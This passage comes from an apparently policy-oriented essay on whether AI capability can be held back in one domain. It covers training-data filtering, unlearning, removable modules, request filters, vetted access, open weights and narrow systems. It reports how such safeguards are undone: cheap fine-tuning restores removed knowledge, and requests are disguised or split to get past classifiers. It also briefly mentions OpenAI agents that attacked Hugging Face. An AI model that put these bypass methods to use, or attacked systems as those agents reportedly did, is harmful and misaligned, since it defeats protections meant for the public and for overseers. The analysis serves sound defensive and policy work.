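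Countries could instead agree on one domain at a time. Arms control has usually worked this way, with separate treaties for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But such treaties can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Still, an engineered virus would threaten the country that released it as well as its enemies, so the United States and China have a common interest in limiting AI's ability to design one. They could agree on that limit before settling what to do about code-breaking, where each hopes to stay ahead of the other.

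## Whether a general-purpose model can be held back in one domain

Separate limits are worth the trouble only if developers can keep a model weak in one domain while it improves in others. How far they can depends on spillover, the capability a model gains in one domain as a by-product of progress in another. Researchers and companies have tried several ways to reduce spillover, with much better results for biological knowledge than for hacking.

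### How progress spills over

To find a security flaw in a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, follow data through it, guess where the programmer made a wrong assumption, and test the guess. Repairing an ordinary bug takes the same skills, so training on bug repair also improves hacking, even if none of the exercises concerns security. Similarly, in biology, working out why an experiment failed takes general chemistry, statistics and practice in reading graphs, whether the experiment involves yeast or a dangerous virus.

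In the invented example, suppose that each point of progress in mathematics adds 0.6 points in cyberattack. If mathematics grows by its full 12 points a year, cyberattack grows by 7.2 points without any training on hacking, which is more than the 6 points society can absorb. Mathematics therefore has to slow to 10 points a year (6 / 0.6), which lowers average progress from 7.7 points a year to 7. Spillover alone then brings cyberattack to its limit, so for every point a developer added by training a model on hacking, mathematics would have to slow by another 1.7 points.

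Lowering the spillover from 0.6 to 0.5 would be enough to let mathematics go back to 12 points.

Whether a model can be held back in one domain depends largely on whether the danger there comes from knowledge or from skill. Instructions for handling a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, which a developer can try to remove from the training data. Skill at reasoning about code comes from millions of documents, and a model trained without them would be useless for programming.

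### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons.

The researchers had another model list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, they used a classifier, a small program trained on labelled examples, to keep the harmless ones for the final stage of training. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%. On one test of biothreat knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers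 saw no loss in unrelated subjects.

They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds, because a run of that length costs less than $100 in computing time, according to an estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining suitable text to be the greater obstacle. The test questions and documents they used cost their creators more than $200,000 to produce, even though they cover fairly harmless stand-in topics.

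Filtering a model's training data removes facts without removing the ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that are hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who has the right passage to read. The filtered models did well when given the passage. A model that can search the web could therefore make up for some of what it never learned, although a person able to find the passage could also read it without the model. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could give trusted users a version connected to a database of the missing facts.

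Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more precisely by removing words and phrases instead of whole documents. They tried to keep medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, out of a model while leaving biology in. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other sciences. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging because the largest commercial models are hundreds of times bigger than any in these experiments.

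Maiwald and colleagues came close to measuring spillover directly. They studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as a chatbot learns from text, and trained some of them without any viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones became better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered ones improved 36% as much (95% interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

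The protection was uneven. Most of the loss in performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly got worse. Someone who already has suitable sequences can also undo the protection, restoring the largest model's performance on viral proteins with about $80 of fine-tuning.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made removed knowledge harder to restore. They filtered medical documents out of the training data but used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they adjusted the model once to make it worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about a billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, compared with three times in their smallest model. The method also made the model somewhat worse at related biology. Undoing it still took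 only 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 0.01% of the amount used in training.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has tried filtering against hacking in a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model in October 2026 and published the weights in early November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once.

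*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that, according to Moonshot, the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up this later training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the public version's training and kept the general coding work.

Moonshot then compared versions of the model on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model is given the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and must make the program run commands it chooses. The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its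 hacking skills*.

Hacking ability would have risen by 57 percentage points if the security material had been left in. Removing it prevented fewer than 10 points of that rise, so the released model kept 83% of the gain. Percentages understate changes near the top of a test, but the model still kept 73% of the gain on the logistic scale behind Epoch AI's index.

In the invented example, those figures mean that cyberattack capability would grow by 15 to 17 points a year instead of 20, but society can absorb only 6. To reach 6, the developer would also have to slow the general training that produces the spillover to between 36% and 41% of its pace, which is only slightly better than slowing everything to 30%.

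This estimate is rough and may be too pessimistic about filtering. Moonshot started from a finished base model, so K3 still had whatever it had learned about hacking in pretraining, and some security material may have got through the later filter. A developer that filtered from the beginning might do better. But this estimate comes from the only public comparison of its kind for a model this large.

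The removal doesn't seem to have weakened the model much in other domains. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A comparison with the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would be better evidence.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai set out to build a better coding agent and got a model that was also very good at finding exploitable flaws. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the risk. The developer of another model, Beam, excluded collections of attack code, malware and descriptions of attackers' methods from training, and also taught the model to refuse requests for attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's remaining hacking ability as "competent but clearly bounded" based on 50 exercises. Because Beam had both protections, the result can't show how much the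 filtering contributed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes AI's particular strength at finding flaws in public code to the large datasets available for training. If much of that data is ordinary code, developers can't filter it out without making the model worse at programming.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a finished model. It would be more convenient than filtering, because a developer could wait until tests revealed a danger and would not have to retrain the model from scratch. One common method, RMU, adjusts the model so that text on the forbidden subject produces random internal activity, while other text produces much the same activity as before.

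Knowledge removed with RMU comes back quickly. Rathi and Radford needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to restore medical knowledge after RMU as after filtering out words and phrases. When Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to their largest filtered model, restoring that knowledge took only about one and a half times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone.

Even further training on harmless text can undo some forms of unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that redirects a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. When they fine-tuned the treated models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection rapidly failed, probably because unlearning mostly blocks the model's usual route to the knowledge, which further training can reopen. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same fine-tuning. A company that adapted a treated model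 to its own documents might therefore restore dangerous knowledge without meaning to.

Circuit breaking is still useful as a second layer of defence. It kept filtered models from using dangerous passages that the researchers put in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. No combination of defences worked once the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

A developer can also design a model from the start so that knowledge of one domain can be removed. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to each layer of a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Training on a virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the shared part of the model only some of the time. Most of the virology knowledge therefore collects in that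 module. A company could switch the module off for the public and on for a hospital laboratory.

In tests with models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off the module for a subject worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data. The modular approach also needs only one training run, so producing five versions of a model, each with different knowledge, takes a fifth as much compute as training five separately filtered models.

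The amount of spillover depends heavily on the subject. Roland and colleagues also ran a test on children's stories, in which a model that never saw a story about deadlines predicted such stories as well as a model trained on all the stories did after 65% of its training. Rathi and Radford's corresponding figure for medicine was one part in 7,000. The two measurements used different methods, but the contrast makes sense because stories about deadlines share almost everything with other stories, while medical texts are full of facts that appear nowhere else.

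Hacking may be more like the stories than like medicine. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, so the experiment shows that a developer can isolate knowledge of those papers, but not that anyone can isolate the skill of breaking into a computer.

### One model with two sets of permissions

Anthropic leaves the dangerous abilities in its best model and restricts who may use them. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company released the same model under two names in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, but when its safeguards detect a request on certain topics, including some in cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Claude Mythos 5, which went at first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing.

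The arrangement has since grown. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes. Fable has strong safeguards in both fields.

This in effect paces access separately for each domain. If the safeguards work, the public gets Fable's full ability at accounting or translation but only the weaker model's ability at hacking. Public access to hacking ability then increases when Anthropic upgrades the weaker model or loosens the safeguards, and Anthropic can time either step to suit defenders.

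Anthropic set the safeguards for Fable 5 cautiously and acknowledged that they sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for people who do security work. If one session in fifty is legitimate security work, the safeguards could interrupt all of those sessions and still trigger in well under 5% of sessions overall. A security researcher who triggers them at least gets an answer from the weaker model instead of a refusal. Verification also takes time, and is probably harder for a student or a volunteer who maintains free software than for a bank.

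Filters classify a request by its text, but an attacker and a defender may ask exactly the same question. People can also disguise a request or divide a harmful project into parts that look harmless. Rathi and Radford note that even classifiers designed for this purpose fail against methods that are easy to find. A stricter filter also interrupts more legitimate work. Vetting users avoids some of this guesswork, though a criminal might steal or borrow an approved account.

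Like early access for defenders, these restrictions do nothing about models inside the company, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### What each method limits

| Method | What it limits | Main weakness | Cost to legitimate users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering training data | Knowledge, and a little skill | The model can use facts it finds elsewhere | Defenders lose the knowledge too |
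| Unlearning | Use of knowledge that largely remains | A little further training restores it | Some damage to neighbouring subjects |
| Removable modules | Knowledge, separately for each group of users | Untested on practical skills | Small for approved users |
| Request filters | Use | People can disguise requests | Interruptions and weaker answers |
| Vetted access | Access | Stolen accounts, and rivals without such limits | Delay, and exclusion of people who cannot get approval |

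Only filtering the training data and using modules keep capability out of the model that the public uses. These methods work best on knowledge, but hacking, the most urgent danger at present, depends mostly on skill. Filtering requests and vetting users can also cover skill, but they give no protection if someone steals the model.

The methods also differ in how precisely they separate attackers from defenders. Filtering withholds knowledge from vaccine researchers and terrorists alike, while vetting can distinguish between them. Filtering is the better choice for knowledge that hardly any legitimate user needs, because the model then has no such knowledge for anyone to steal or coax out.

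A developer can combine these methods. It could filter the most dangerous virology out of the training data, put the rest in a module for approved laboratories, and check everyone else's requests. For hacking, it would have to rely mainly on checking requests and approving users.

### Published weights

All these safeguards become weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove the filters, retrain the model and keep it forever. The only remaining protection is that the model lacks whatever the developer left out of it, and further training can restore much of that.

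The safeguards on published models are not always strict to begin with. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in a joint evaluation by the British and American testing bodies, Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software. The model's limited ability offered more protection than its safeguards did. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

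That gap does not last long. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare models on Epoch AI's index for hacking. In October the best model with published weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Models with published weights were therefore six to seven months behind. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so the lag could be somewhat longer or shorter.

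An access limit lasts roughly as long as the lag. If every leading company restricts a new hacking ability to approved users, everyone else can get it from a published model about half a year later. An exceptional model may stay ahead longer. Claude Mythos Preview scored 165. If published models gain 14 points a year, as the best models do on the general index, they will match it in about March 2027, nearly 11 months after Anthropic introduced it.

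Half a year is more than four times the 43 days that organisations typically take to finish patching known flaws, but only about a quarter of the two years that hospitals need in the earlier example. An access limit can therefore give organisations time for repairs already under way, but not for rebuilding old systems or training new security staff.

Some attacks don't require the newest AI abilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published patches to the flaws they fixed, and built attacks before the patches had reached users. In an isolated test environment, it broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, but it could not break into Chrome. With such models available, defenders have to get patches to users faster, even if companies with closed models withhold their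 best ones.

Moonshot has a partial answer to the problem. Maier reports that the company does not want published weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that published models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. But staying behind the leaders does not by itself limit how fast Moonshot moves, because if the closed companies double their pace, Moonshot can double its pace too.

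One developer's restraint also has little effect when others publish similar models. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another model with public weights, scored 85.7%. By that measure, an attacker could have done better by downloading the DeepSeek model.

### Building narrow systems instead

If general-purpose models are hard to hold back in one domain, developers could build more specialised ones. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for a version of this in *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human. He wants people to close off AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and to develop what he calls Tool AI instead.

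Tool AI includes narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, but also general models that only answer questions, and combinations of limited systems that people can supervise. Aguirre thinks these could provide almost everything people want from AI. Medicine already has biologists and chemists, so it needs better tools for them more than it needs AI to replace them. He accepts that cures would take longer and considers this a real drawback. But he argues that humanity can wait and still build more powerful AI later, whereas it might be unable to undo a catastrophe.

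Narrow systems are attractive for pacing because their abilities are separated by design. A program that only predicts protein shapes cannot hack a bank, so a regulator could let it improve as fast as its developers liked without advancing AI's hacking ability. Developers would also have no hacking ability to remove from the program afterwards.

A narrow system can still be dangerous in its own domain. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied are among the most specialised AI systems, and the concern is that they are useful for understanding viruses. Building narrow systems also cannot separate domains that rely on the same skills. A model built only for programming would know nothing about virology but would still be good at finding flaws in software.

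The economic objection is that general models have overtaken many specialised ones. The best hacking models in public use are general-purpose, as are the best programming models. Moonshot trains one model on hundreds of domains together and reports gains in all of them. A company that built hundreds of narrow models would have to pay repeatedly for the training they have in common, or start from a general model and face the original problem of holding it back in one domain.

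Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. They use the language models mostly for reading papers, writing and programming, so these models supplement the specialised tools more than they replace them. A ban on general models would take away that help. A policy of preferring narrow systems for the most hazardous work, where a good one exists, would be easier to defend.

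### Which domains look separable

Specialised biological and nuclear knowledge looks the easiest to separate from other knowledge. It appears in distinctive documents, and filtering removes much of it with little harm to knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues all found that the effect of filtering grew with model size, but in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments filtering alone worsened medical answers by about the same amount at every size. The evidence comes from small models and written tests. A much larger model might work out missing facts from general science or look them up. No one has shown that filtering stops a model from helping with practical laboratory work, where general skill at finding mistakes may matter more than any particular fact.

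Moonshot's figures suggest that hacking ability is hard to separate from programming ability within a model. While the weights remain private, however, access controls can fairly easily restrict hacking and leave programming available. A regulator could use such controls to delay the spread of hacking ability by about half a year without slowing programming, but they would not slow the growth of that ability.

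Code-breaking is probably also hard to separate from mathematics. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 were new discoveries, so they were not in any document a filter could have removed. A developer could slow the work by leaving cryptography literature out of the training data, but a model that excels at mathematics could reconstruct some of that literature. Restricting research and access is more realistic than filtering.

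AI R&D looks like the hardest domain to separate from a model's general abilities. It consists largely of programming, mathematics and designing experiments, which are also among the abilities customers pay for. A filter that made a model bad at AI research would also make it bad at engineering. A company can restrict its own use of new models for AI research, as Anthropic does with its 14-day wait, but the models remain capable of it, and any customer allowed to use them for ordinary programming has access to most of that capability.

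In office work, the same ability that makes a model useful for bookkeeping also displaces bookkeepers, so developers can't hold back one without the other. A government that wanted to reduce the disruption would have to limit how quickly employers adopt AI, or help workers adapt faster.
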